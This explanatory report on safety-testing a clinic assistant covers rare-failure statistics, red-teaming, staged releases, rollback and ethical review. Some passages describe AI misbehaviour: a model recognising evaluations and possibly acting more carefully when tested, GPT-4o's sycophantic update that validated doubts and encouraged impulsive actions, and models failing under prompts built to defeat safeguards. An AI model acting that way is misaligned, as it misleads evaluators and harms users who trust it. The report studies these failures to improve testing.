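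Published guidance on this arithmetic can be wrong. In a guest article in the pilot report, a co-founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI writes that about 10,000 prompts are enough to catch, with 99.99% confidence, a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time, and IMDA's guide repeats the figure. The chance of seeing at least one such failure in 10,000 prompts is actually about 63%, and reaching 99.99% would take roughly 92,000 prompts.

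Testing only emergencies gives a much tighter bound. The clinic company expects about 1,000 of them in a million exchanges. If the assistant handles 300 representative emergencies correctly, the upper bound on its failure rate in emergencies is 1%, or ten missed emergencies a month. Getting the same bound from ordinary exchanges would take 300,000 tests without a failure.

This shortcut depends on the company's estimate of how common emergencies are. If they are twice as common as expected, the bound doubles to 20 missed emergencies a month. The test cases must also resemble real emergencies and differ from one another, since 300 rewordings of ten situations provide much less information than 300 situations. A single failure among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%, or 16 missed emergencies a month.

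An imperfect grader also weakens the result. If it catches only 80% of dangerous replies and flags none in 300, the upper bound on the rate of dangerous replies is 3/(0.8 × 300), or 1.25%. The clinician should probably grade every reply in this set.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Jones and colleagues try to get around the rule of three by estimating the probability that each query produces a bad answer, which they call its elicitation probability. A patient's message might draw a safe reply 99 times and a dangerous one the hundredth time, so a test that runs the message once will probably record a success. One way to estimate the probability is to run the query many times and count the bad answers.

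They then look at the worst queries. Testing more queries tends to turn up worse ones, and Jones and colleagues found that the increase follows a regular pattern. They convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises. Near the top of the range, the score that only one query in *n* exceeds roughly obeys

log(1/*n*) = *a*ψ + *b*

This is a straight line, so the researchers estimate *a* and *b* from the ten highest scores in a small test and extend the line to a larger *n*. They can then forecast the worst query that a large deployment will meet, even if the small test produced no bad answers.

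The forecasts were fairly good. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all their tests of the worst query in misuse, 72% of forecasts were that close. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. Underestimates matter because they could persuade a company to launch too soon.

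A factor of ten is still a wide margin for the clinic company, since it could mean one missed emergency a month or ten. Jones and colleagues also studied a different problem, mostly attempts to extract instructions for making dangerous substances, along with multiple-choice questions about harmful actions by AI systems. They extrapolated by a factor of 1,000 at most, just enough to get from 1,000 test messages to a million exchanges, and assumed that users would send the same mix of queries after launch as in the test.

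The method would also be hard for a small company to copy. Many of their experiments used the model's own probabilities for particular words, which a company buying access may not be able to see. When they measured the risk by repetition instead, they ran 10,000 queries at least 100 times each, which produced at least a million answers, more than any clinician could grade. The clinic company could run its 300 emergency messages 20 times each and have the clinician study the ten that most often get bad answers. This simpler test would identify the messages the product handles worst, though it would not produce a reliable forecast.

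Newer methods need fewer samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows how to estimate failure probabilities of around one in 10,000 for a given query from 500 samples. Ordinary sampling would have about a 5% chance of producing one such failure in 500 attempts. The method draws answers from a deliberately unsafe model, where bad ones are common, and then corrects for how much less likely the tested model is to give them. A small company would need an unsafe model and access to the tested model's probabilities, so the method is more practical for suppliers. It also covers one query at a time and does not estimate how often patients will send that query.

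Choosing test prompts remains a problem for every method. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated how often 12 models would give answers that used extreme amounts of computing resources. The estimates varied substantially between models and between sets of prompts, so a company cannot reuse a forecast when its supplier replaces the model.

OpenAI draws its test messages from real past conversations. It removes identifying details and has a new model write the next reply, then reviews those replies to estimate how often the model will misbehave after release. Across several releases, the typical estimate was wrong by a factor of 1.5, although the worst errors were around ten times larger. OpenAI says the method cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. The clinic company's missed emergencies, at one in 100,000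 exchanges, would be only just above that limit.

Before launch, the company has no conversations of its own to replay. It could ask clinics for old patient messages, with permission and with names removed, but a clinician would have to mark the right response to each one, as Changi General Hospital found when it prepared historical records for testing. The company will get better material from its early users.

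### What the supplier's tests leave open

A supplier's test results help a company choose a model. If one model refuses dangerous requests much less reliably than another, the company can avoid it without running its own tests. But good results for a model do not show that a product built on it is safe. Goh, Khoo and colleagues point out in *Measuring What Matters* (2025) that instructions, retrieved documents and filters all change how safe an application is.

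The model's published scores also need careful reading. After a joint exercise by several countries' AI safety institutes, NIST reported that small differences in method can greatly affect results, including which version of the model is tested and whether it has been compressed to reduce running costs. The clinic company should ask whether the scores refer to the exact version it is buying. It may not get a full answer, because suppliers have become less open. Stanford HAI reports that the average score on an index of developers' transparency fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025.

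Scores from normal use are also a poor guide to how a model handles attacks. On AILuminate, a safety benchmark, several leading models earned ratings of "Good" or "Very Good" in normal use, but every model tested was less safe when testers used prompts designed to defeat its safeguards. The company should also ask for results under attack, and expect its own product to do worse with a determined attacker than with a cooperative patient.

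Some independent testers who check suppliers' models told Axios that developers now give them days to examine a new model, when they used to have weeks. They often share one connection with other testers and soon reach its usage limit. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluation group METR, said these problems arise because the arrangement is voluntary, so testers have to stay on good terms with the companies they assess. These few accounts don't establish how common short testing periods are, but they suggest that larger companies also face pressure to launch quickly.

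Most of this outside testing concerns dangers such as hacking and biological weapons. Even with months to test, outsiders would be unlikely to discover that a clinic's assistant mishandles chest pain, so the company making the assistant needs to run its own tests.

Models can also distinguish some tests from real use. OpenAI had GPT-5.2 classify conversations as real use or evaluation. It labelled real conversations as evaluations 5.4% of the time and replayed ones 5.1% of the time, but it identified some traditional tests almost every time. If a model behaves more carefully when it detects a test, it will look safer in testing than it is. Nobody has shown that this affects how a clinic assistant sorts patients by urgency, but the company still has good reason to make its test messages realistic, with the typing errors, irrelevant details and half-finished sentences that patients send.

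### Is red-teaming mostly for show?

Some researchers suspect that companies use red-teaming to look responsible. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and Sinha (2024) reviewed recent industry exercises and a large body of research, and found little clarity about the role red-teaming should play in regulation. They accept that red-teaming can be valuable and that companies may do it effectively in private, but they object to presenting it as a remedy for every risk, which they say verges on "security theater".

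The Singapore pilot shows that organisations can test real products in a few weeks at moderate cost. However, the AI Verify Foundation and IMDA chose not to see the test results, so we can't learn from the pilot how many serious faults the testers found or whether anyone fixed them. The firms that took part also sell testing. Microsoft's evidence has a similar weakness, because Bullwinkel and colleagues describe their own team's work. They give convincing examples of individual faults, but don't compare products that went through red-teaming with similar products that did not.

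Red-teaming a clinic assistant can find specific faults that the company can fix. If a tester gets the assistant to reveal another patient's appointment, for example, the company can remove the assistant's access to that record. Finding no faults is only weak evidence of safety, so a company is much more open to criticism when it presents that result as proof.

A clinic considering the product can judge the red-teaming by asking for the record of the tests. The record should state which version the company tested, who wrote and graded the cases, how many there were, what went wrong, what the company changed as a result and which failures remain. If the company can't name any change it made because of the red-teaming, the clinic should give the exercise little weight.

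## How does a staged release work, and how large should each stage be?

A staged release usually begins with the company's own staff. Microsoft first gives a new version of a service to the employees responsible for it, then to all its employees, and then to a group of outside users about ten times larger. The remaining users get it in increasingly large groups.

### Stages for a clinic assistant

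The clinic company could use the plan below. Each clinic has 1,000 patients, so the third stage covers half of one clinic.

| Stage | What the company measures | Stop rule | Who decides to continue | How rollback works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff: ten employees and invented patients, one week | Whether bookings, alerts and logs work | An alert fails to reach the nurse | Lead engineer | Engineers restore the last version |
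| Invited testers: 50 patients, two weeks, with a nurse approving every reply | How often the nurse corrects a reply | The nurse blocks a dangerous reply | Clinician | The nurse answers patients directly |
| Limited group: 500 patients, one month | Every conversation, which staff read the same day | One serious failure | Founder and clinician | Messages go to reception, and staff telephone affected patients |
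| Growing share: 1,500 patients, then three times as many each month | All messages about symptoms, a random sample of the rest, and complaints | One serious failure at 1,500 patients, and a preset failure rate after that | Founder and clinician | The newest group loses access, or everyone does if the fault is general |
| Everyone: 50,000 patients | The same, plus emergency admissions | The preset failure rate | Founder and clinician, again at every major change | All clinics return to the last version or to reception |

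Staff could feasibly read every conversation in the third stage. At 15 seconds per exchange, 10,000 exchanges take about 42 hours a month, or two hours per working day. At full launch, the same work would take more than 4,000 hours a month. The company could then read only the messages that mention symptoms, which would take about 83 hours a month if they were one message in 50, but staff would miss most disclosures of other patients' records.

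A company can also limit what the product does:

- **Features.** The assistant might only book appointments at first.
- **Autonomy.** It might change the calendar itself only after a receptionist has approved its proposals for several months.
- **Spending.** A daily cap on each clinic's use of the model stops a software loop or an attacker from running up a large bill overnight.
- **Verified users.** Only patients whose identity the clinic has checked can log in, which makes impersonation harder.

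These limits often protect patients better than a smaller group does. Limiting a stage to 500 patients makes wrongly cancelled scans rarer, but a receptionist who checks every cancellation can prevent them. The company should relax one limit at a time. If it adds patients and removes the receptionist's check in the same week, it will struggle to tell which change caused a new problem.

### Comparing patients at the same stage

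Watching a product's metrics after each expansion to more users is a weak test. According to *Safe Velocity* (Xia, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2019), use of a product varies so much from day to day that a before-and-after comparison reliably detects only changes of about 10% or more. The method they developed at Microsoft adds an A/B test to each stage, so that holidays and busy Mondays affect users of the old and new versions equally.

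The researchers tested the method on hundreds of releases of Microsoft Office. In the two employee stages, 35% of releases produced a statistically significant change in a basic measure of quality, such as the crash rate, and 79% of those changes showed up within three days. About 30% of releases also produced a significant change in the two later stages, which included outside users, so a product that passes the early stages can still show unexpected changes later.

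The number of users needed in each group is roughly

*n* = 16σ² / (Δμ)²

where μ is the average of the measure, σ its standard deviation and Δ the relative change that the company wants to detect. Suppose the clinic assistant passes 10% of messages to a nurse, and the company wants to know whether a new version raises that to 11%. Treating exchanges as independent, it needs about 14,400 in each group, which is 720 patients for a month.

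Experiments on rare failures need impractically large samples. To detect that a failure rate has risen from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000, the company would need about 160,000 exchanges in each group, or a month of exchanges with 8,000 patients. A small company can use experiments to measure common things such as the nurse's workload, but it has to find serious failures one at a time.

### How many patients before a failure appears?

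Suppose one exchange in 10,000 results in a missed emergency, a disclosed record or a dangerously wrong booking. If each patient has 20 exchanges a month, the clinic company could expect the following results from a month at each stage size. The last column assumes the company notices only one failure in five.

| Patients | Exchanges | Expected serious failures | Chance of at least one | Chance of noticing at least one |
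|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 10% | 2% |
| 500 | 10,000 | 1 | 63% | 18% |
| 1,500 | 30,000 | 3 | 95% | 45% |
| 7,500 | 150,000 | 15 | Over 99.9% | 95% |
| 50,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

If staff notice every failure, a month with 1,500 patients will probably reveal the problem. If they notice only one in five, the company needs 7,500 patients for the same chance of finding it, and about 15 of them will suffer a serious failure that month. Better detection is therefore more useful than a larger stage. The company can estimate its detection rate by adding invented bad conversations to the review queue and counting how many the reviewers catch.

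Stage size also doesn't change how many failures it takes, on average, for someone to notice one. If one failure in five is noticed, the average is five, whether the product is in one clinic or 50. But a smaller stage reduces how many more failures occur before the company can react. If news of the noticed failure takes two weeks to reach the company, perhaps because the patient complains to the clinic first, about 47 more will happen in that time at full launch, compared with an expected half of one, roughly, in a stage of 500 patients.

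A company can use larger stages if it learns of failures within hours. If reports take weeks to arrive, it should keep the stages small and make each one last longer than the reporting delay.

### How quickly should the stages grow?

If staff see no failures in a stage of *N* exchanges, the failure rate could still be as high as 3/*N*, by the rule of three. A next stage *k* times larger could then have up to 3*k* failures. That means up to about 30 failures for a tenfold enlargement, like Microsoft's first step outside the company, and up to nine for a threefold one. If staff notice only one failure in five, those limits rise to 150 and 45.

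The clinic company needs two tenfold steps or five threefold steps to get from 500 patients to 50,000. At one month per stage, the more cautious threefold steps take three months longer. That delay seems justified when a failure can injure someone. For a product that suggests recipes, tenfold steps would be reasonable.

Going slowly isn't always safer, however. Xu, Duan and Huang (2018), in *SQR*, studied how LinkedIn released new features. The company ran more than 5,000 experiments a year, and a typical one went through four expansions of about six days each. Staff often kept a feature at 5% of users because they had seen no significant effect yet, although a group that small could rarely show whether there was one. In one of the paper's examples, a feature that cuts revenue by 1% does more damage in two weeks with 10% of users than in two days with 50%, and only the shorter test can detect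 the loss.

Their answer was to calculate whether each enlargement carried a tolerable risk:

*R* = |δ| × *r* × *q*

Here δ is the relative change in a measure, *r* is the share of users the feature affects and *q* is the share who would receive it. LinkedIn enlarged the group if *R* was below a limit the measure's owner had set. The calculation used a minimum value for both *r* and *q*, so a terrible feature remained risky even if it reached few people. When Xu and colleagues replayed 484 past experiments, the method stopped 29% of them early. The rest would have reached half of LinkedIn's users in a median of 12 days, about half the time they actually took.

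A clinic company can set a tolerable risk in advance, as LinkedIn did, but it should not copy LinkedIn's settings. Xu and colleagues accepted up to a 20% chance of expanding the release of a feature that was too risky, and only a 1% chance of wrongly holding back a safe one. If the data were still unclear after seven days, their system recommended going ahead. These settings suit a website that can quickly spot and remove a bad feature. But in its first week with 500 patients, the clinic assistant would have only about a 21% chance of producing a serious failure, so a week without one would be very weak evidence that the assistant is safe.

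The choice of stop rule involves the same trade-off. Suppose the company has decided not to expand if more than one exchange in 100,000 fails seriously. The table shows the chance that each rule halts the release during a month with 1,500 patients, assuming staff notice every failure.

| Stop rule | True rate ten times the limit | True rate exactly at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Halt at the first serious failure | 95% | 26% |
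| Halt at the second | 80% | 4% |

Halting only after a second failure comes close to LinkedIn's balance. Halting at the first is better for the clinic company, because an unnecessary halt delays the launch by a few weeks, whereas missing the problem could lead to 100 serious failures a month at full launch.

### Who can stop a release, and what rollback requires

Any employee, nurse or receptionist should be able to pause the assistant without asking permission, but resuming or enlarging the release should require approval from both the founder and the clinician. In LinkedIn's system, the engineers responsible for keeping the site running and other key staff had to approve a release plan before it began, and the plan was then locked. Fixing the plan in advance matters more in a company of ten, where the person who wants to relax a stop rule may be the one who promised a clinic a launch date.

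Some stops should be automatic. Microsoft's teams could have their system shut down a release if key measures fell dramatically. The clinic company could program the assistant to stop answering whenever the service that alerts the nurse is down. Software can't reliably recognise missed emergencies, so people still have to look for them.

To roll back, the company needs saved copies of the old instructions, documents and software. The old model must also still be available, which is partly outside the company's control. In mid-June 2026, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5, a model made by Anthropic, and Fortune (2026) reported that global access returned about two weeks later. In the meantime, a company that had built its assistant on Fable 5 might have had no working version to roll back to. The clinic company should test a second model in advance, or agree with each clinic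 how reception will handle the messages.

Restoring the old software doesn't undo what the new version did. Patients may already have followed its advice, and appointments may still be on the wrong dates. The company needs a log that records which version answered each patient, so staff can find and telephone the people affected. It should also practise the whole procedure during the staff stage, since a rollback that nobody has tried may fail in an emergency.

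### What a staged release misses

A failure can be too rare or too slow for a stage to reveal. If one in 100,000 exchanges involves a missed emergency, the company has only about a 26% chance of seeing one in a month, even with 1,500 patients. If the assistant books a follow-up scan three months late, nothing will look wrong until after a one-month stage has ended. Clinics could catch some of these cases by comparing their patients' emergency admissions with the assistant's logs every month, including after full launch.

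Early users also differ from later ones. In 2017, Microsoft tested a new default layout for Word on Android phones with people who had volunteered to try early versions. Most of those who sent feedback liked it because it made editing easier. But according to Xia and colleagues, only about 30% of users edited documents, and engagement fell among those who just read them, so Microsoft redesigned the feature. Patients who volunteer to try a clinic assistant are probably more comfortable with technology than the average patient, and perhaps healthier. After the invited stage, the company should therefore choose patients at random and let them opt out.

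Even a large and representative stage will mislead a company that measures the wrong thing. OpenAI learned this in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes it as validating users' doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive actions.

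The update generally scored well on prepared tests, and a small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' unease and launched the update.

The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals the model learned from, which OpenAI believes probably made it more agreeable. The A/B test also relied partly on those ratings. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, so the bias that may have helped cause the problem also made it look like an improvement in the test.

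OpenAI began the full rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began returning users to the old version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a few days exposed a huge number of people to the new version.

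A slower rollout would have exposed fewer people, as a release to 1% of those users would have reached five million. But it would not have fixed the measurements, and more weeks of thumbs-up ratings might only have made OpenAI more confident. The rollback worked because people read the model's responses.

OpenAI promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B results look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early. That should produce more detailed feedback, though volunteers may again differ from other users.

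The clinic company could easily repeat the mistake if it relied on patients' ratings, since patients may like an assistant that wrongly reassures them. Satisfaction scores can help the company judge the booking process, but it should decide whether to continue the release based on the clinician's review of the conversations.

### Staging against misuse: GPT-2

The clinic company uses stages to find accidents. Developers of powerful models also use them to give others time to prepare for deliberate misuse. OpenAI's release of GPT-2 is the best-known early example.

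GPT-2 could write plausible paragraphs on almost any subject, and OpenAI worried that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. In February 2019 the company published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full version, with 1.5 billion, in November. Each stage introduced a larger model, and every published version was open to everyone.

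Meanwhile OpenAI gave the larger versions to outside researchers. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes what they learned. Readers gave text from the largest version a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, only slightly above the 6.72 for the next largest. A detector recognised about 95% of the largest version's text, which OpenAI considered too low to rely on the detector alone. Researchers also showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI found no strong evidence that anyone had misused the versions already published.

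That last finding may mean that the delay prevented misuse, or that GPT-2 was never very dangerous, and we can't tell which from the release. The stages gave researchers time to do useful work, but OpenAI did not fully control how much. In August 2019, two computer science graduates from Brown University published their own copy of the largest version, three months before OpenAI released the original.

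### Claude Mythos Preview and early access for defenders

Anthropic had stronger evidence of danger in April 2026. Its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One of them, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. The same skill would help criminals, so Anthropic decided not to make the model generally available.

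Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) opened the model to a group of large technology companies and other defenders, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so they could find and repair flaws in their own products. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits.

On 2 June the company announced a second stage, with about 150 more organisations in fields such as power, water and healthcare. By then the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company said a general release would need safeguards against misuse that, to its knowledge, no developer had yet built. In October it began offering security professionals three tiers of access to its most capable models, depending on the kind of work they do.

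We can judge how useful the model was to defenders from the number of flaws found, but not how many attacks the head start prevented. Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone repairs it, and Anthropic acknowledges that checking, reporting and repairing flaws had become the bottleneck.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models this kind of release mathematically. In it, a developer can release a new AI model to everyone, withhold it from everyone, or give it to defenders first and to everyone else after a chosen delay. An attacker and a defender then race to exploit or repair the same software flaw. The attacker has to find the flaw and write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of it. The defender has to find the flaw, then write, test and release a repair, which users take about nine weeks to install.

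In each one-week round, a player attempts one step and succeeds with a probability that depends on its AI model. A step with success probability κ takes 1/κ weeks on average, and adding these averages gives the expected length of the race. The table shows this calculation for a single flaw, using the probabilities that Landolt and colleagues estimated for Mythos Preview and for Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6.

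| Who has Mythos Preview | Attacker has a working exploit | Defender releases a repair |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Nobody | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Defenders only | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

A better AI model speeds up both the attacker and the defender, but the defender still finishes second because it has more steps to complete. Early access speeds up only the defender, which on average puts it ahead. In the full model of this race, the attacker can also study a repair once it is public to work out what the flaw was.

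Landolt and colleagues found that giving attackers and defenders steadily better models, from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, raised the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 and barely changed the defender's losses. For Mythos Preview, with two flaws present, the best policy was 24 weeks of early access, which cut the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27. When they varied their estimates at random to reflect uncertainty, early access was the best policy in 80% to 95% of trials, depending on which model replaced which.

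The ranking of the three policies is more believable than the 168-day figure. The success probabilities were estimated rather than measured. Landolt and colleagues had GPT-5.1 play five security experts and estimate them from test results, and five versions of one model may well make the same mistakes. The best delay fell to 12 weeks with one flaw instead of two. They also had to assume a weekly cost of delay for the developer, and a higher cost shortens the best delay.

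The ranking also depends on assuming that the developer cares about the defender's losses, which a company short of money may not. It assumes too that no attacker obtains the new AI model early and that no competitor releases a similar one. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within six to 12 months, so the assumption about competitors can hold only for a limited time. On the other hand, the ranking assumes that the defender can see exactly how far the attacker has got, which real defenders cannot do.

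A clinic assistant is of little use to attackers, so its maker does not need such a scheme. A young company selling a tool that finds flaws in software would face Anthropic's choice on a smaller scale. It could sell first to organisations that want to examine their own code, after checking that the code belongs to them.

### Stages before open weights, but no rollback after

All the stages described so far depend on the company controlling access to the model, and it gives up that control when it publishes the model's weights. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that OpenAI could return ChatGPT's users to the earlier version of GPT-4o, but had no reliable way to recall gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month.

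The stages therefore have to come before publication. Z.AI, a Chinese developer, released its model GLM-5.3 this way in 2026. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, report that selected security partners first tested the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then widened access, including through its own servers, and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Some of the framework's contributors work for Z.AI, so this is partly the company's account of its own conduct.

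The framework sorts models by risk. If the risk is broadly acceptable even after someone has modified the model, the developer can publish the weights. If it is tolerable only with safeguards, the developer should release the model in stages or restrict access. If it is unacceptable, the developer should suspend the release. Tse and colleagues add that a developer who discovers an unacceptable risk only after publication has to rely on other organisations to limit the damage.

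Access through the developer's own servers also reveals only some of the risks of publishing a model for download. Users there normally can't switch off the filters around the model or retrain it to remove its safeguards, but people with a downloaded copy can do both. The developer should therefore attempt these modifications itself and test the result before publishing. A cautious developer would also set stricter limits for a published model, which it can't withdraw, than for one it hosts.

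Few developers report using stages. Casper and colleagues looked at the documentation of 16 prominent open-weight models, including the image generator Stable Diffusion, and found no mention of staged deployment. Some developers may have used stages without saying so. Researchers have proposed technical compromises, such as keeping part of the model on the developer's server, but these are slow or unproven for large models.

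Open weights give a company that builds on someone else's model control over which version it uses. The clinic company could keep its own copy of a downloaded model, so no supplier could change or withdraw the version it had tested, and the company could always return to it. But it would also have to watch for newly discovered faults and install the corrections itself, because the developer can't repair a copy on the clinic company's servers.

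## How can ethical review change what gets built?

The clinic company can test how often its assistant misses an emergency, but testing can't settle whether software should be answering patients' questions about symptoms at all. People consider that kind of question in an ethical review, ideally before anyone has built much.

The reviewers ask whether the product should exist, since a plain booking form might meet most of the need. They ask which people it will affect without their consent, such as patients who telephone and find that the assistant has given away the day's appointments. They examine the company's financial incentives. If the company charges for every message handled without staff, it earns less each time the assistant calls a nurse. It could then profit from keeping patients away from nurses even if the assistant passed every test. The reviewers also decide which uses the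 company will refuse, even when a customer offers to pay.

### A short review when choosing an idea

Review costs least before a company has committed itself to an idea. Jung, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Making the Right Thing*, designed a one-hour workshop for comparing several ideas at once:

1. Someone fills in a card for each idea, stating who pays, who uses the product, who runs the service and who else it affects. The card also lists what the system would do and what data it needs.
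2. Each person takes about five minutes to rate an idea high, medium or low on 15 questions, which cover revenue and running costs as well as bias, misuse and harm to others.
3. A facilitator puts the ratings side by side and steers the discussion towards the disagreements.
4. The team places each idea on a grid of risk against benefit.

The researchers tried a version of it on 15 professionals in four teams, who played employees of an invented education company and judged six ideas. All four teams rated two ideas, a system for grading teachers and one for detecting exam cheating from students' faces and movements, as high in risk and low in benefit. The teams agreed quickly about risks but argued longer about benefits, because members kept asking who would receive them. For example, school districts would pay for the teacher-grading system, while teachers would bear the risk.

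Participants also redesigned ideas without being asked. One suggested that an essay-grading system show teachers sample essays for comparison instead of giving scores. Most of these changes concerned the business rather than the technology, which is encouraging for a company that buys its AI model.

Unlike real founders, these teams had nothing to lose by rejecting an idea, because none of the ideas was theirs. Participants from startups said their employers chose products largely by speed and often wanted a first version within days. The few participants who helped choose products at work said that board members or investors often overrode them.

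### A written impact assessment

A written assessment examines one idea more closely. In Microsoft's four-step guide to modelling harm, the writer defines the product's purpose, describes how people will use it, lists everyone it could affect and considers how it could harm each of them. *Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) used these steps in an experiment.

Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review, which examines proposals for AI research, also requires researchers to give, for each risk, a general principle for reducing it and the design decision that puts the principle into practice. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021) explain in *ESR* that they added this requirement because researchers were naming risks and then arguing that the risks were unlikely. When one team planning to measure stress at work wrote that it would take privacy seriously, the reviewers asked for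 specific design features. By the same standard, the clinic company would have to go beyond promising confidentiality and specify that the assistant can open only the record of the patient who has logged in.

Many people who build on language models do not routinely think about how their products could cause harm. Wang and colleagues interviewed ten Google employees who wrote instructions for such models. None of the six without expertise in responsible AI usually considered possible harms as they wrote. The researchers then built Farsight, a tool that works beside the window where a developer writes instructions. It finds similar cases in the AI Incident Database and uses a language model to suggest how people might use the product and whom it could harm. In the full version, the developer can edit and extend those suggestions.

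In a test of Farsight, 42 people first listed the harms that an email summariser might cause. Each person then examined another product with Farsight, with a lighter version of it, or with a written guide based partly on Microsoft's. Finally, everyone listed the harms of an article summariser without help. On average, people who had used Farsight listed 2.42 more harms than at the start, those who had used the lighter version listed 3.00 more, and those who had read the guide listed 0.14 fewer.

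Seven raters judged the extra harms to be, on average, no more likely or severe than the earlier ones. But the raters hardly agreed with one another. Their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The last exercise took place in the same session, so the experiment can't show whether the habit lasts. Farsight gives no help with reducing harms, so a company that uses it gets a longer list of harms and still has to decide what to do about them.

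### A panel with outside members

The Ethics and Society Review also has a panel, and researchers who win an AI grant from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) can't receive the funds until they have completed the review. At least two academics read each proposal, one who knows its field and one from a different discipline. They score their concern from 1 to 5 and write comments. The panel then discusses the most worrying proposals and either recommends funding or asks the researchers to respond. It can recommend rejection as a last resort, but HAI makes the final decision.

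In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It asked for a response on all six large ones and ten of the 35 small ones, and eventually supported them all. One large proposal was for an AI tutor that would learn to keep students engaged. The panel pointed out that the software might focus on students who were likely to stay anyway and neglect those at risk of dropping out. The researchers promised to test it with diverse groups and to consult experts on educational equality.

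On 26 of the 35 small proposals, panel members raised an ethical issue that the researchers had not mentioned. This is good evidence that outsiders notice things a project's own team misses, but the evidence that review changes designs is weaker. In a survey answered by 23 of the 35 lead researchers, 58% said the review had influenced their design, but only four of 16 people interviewed could name a concrete change. Six others said it was too early to tell. Bernstein and colleagues also run the review they studied, and they did not measure researchers' attitudes beforehand.

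By November 2024 the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals, worth over $67 million, according to Stanford HAI's (2024) submission to the US National Science Foundation. Bias came up in 80% of projects, deliberate misuse in 61% and worsening inequality in 60%. Errors by the tool itself, which most testing checks for, came up in 34%.

In an example from the submission that resembles the clinic assistant, researchers propose a tool to help clinicians make decisions. They acknowledge that clinicians may trust it too much, and promise that it will support their judgement without replacing it. The panel might reply that this principle is not enough, and ask which part of the design puts it into practice. At the clinic company, asking the same question would reveal that a receptionist can give approval with one click, without reading anything.

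A company of ten can't assemble professors from nine departments, but it could pay a nurse and a patient with no ties to it for two hours' work each. The patient would add a perspective that Stanford's panel lacked, since it had no members from the communities the research might affect.

### What gives a review force

Axon, which makes Taser stun weapons and police body cameras, had an AI ethics board of outside experts. The Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) credits the board with helping to keep facial recognition out of Axon's products and persuading the company to withdraw a tool that collected data from social media.

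In 2022 the board voted 8–4 against even a small trial in which police would have used Taser-armed drones only where an officer might otherwise fire a gun. A few weeks later, after a gunman attacked a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a much larger plan to station armed drones and surveillance cameras in schools and other public places. The members had pleaded with Axon to hold back, and they said the announcement broke its commitment to consult them.

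Nine of the 13 members of Axon's ethics board resigned, and the company paused its Taser drone project (Government Fleet, *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone*, 2022). Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, had promoted the idea since at least 2019 (Fortune, 2022). He said he wanted to start a public conversation. Barry Friedman, who resigned from the board, replied that this "was really just jumping over the head of the board" (Fronteras Desk, *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*).

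The ethics board's advice worked at Axon while the company was willing to take it. Once the chief executive was determined to go ahead, the board's members had no power to stop him except by embarrassing the company. The resignations probably contributed to the pause, but members who resign can't use that form of pressure again.

A company therefore needs a named person who can stop a launch. At the clinic company this should be the clinician, who already has to approve each stage of the release. Her contract should protect her from dismissal for saying no, because otherwise she would have little real authority.

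If nobody is named as responsible for ethical review, everyone may assume that somebody else is. Engineers often see product managers, who set a team's priorities, as the people who decide ethical questions. But when Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 product managers for *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, the managers mostly saw themselves as upholding rules set by their superiors. Some assumed that another team had already checked the product. One said that promotions depended on shipping products.

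The researchers also surveyed 303 people in product roles. About 77% said it was harder to use generative AI responsibly because it was unclear what "responsibility" looks like. About 20% had taken none of the eight precautions listed, and only 14% had done red-teaming or similar tests. The survey probably understates testing among those who build AI products, because it included people who only use AI tools at work.

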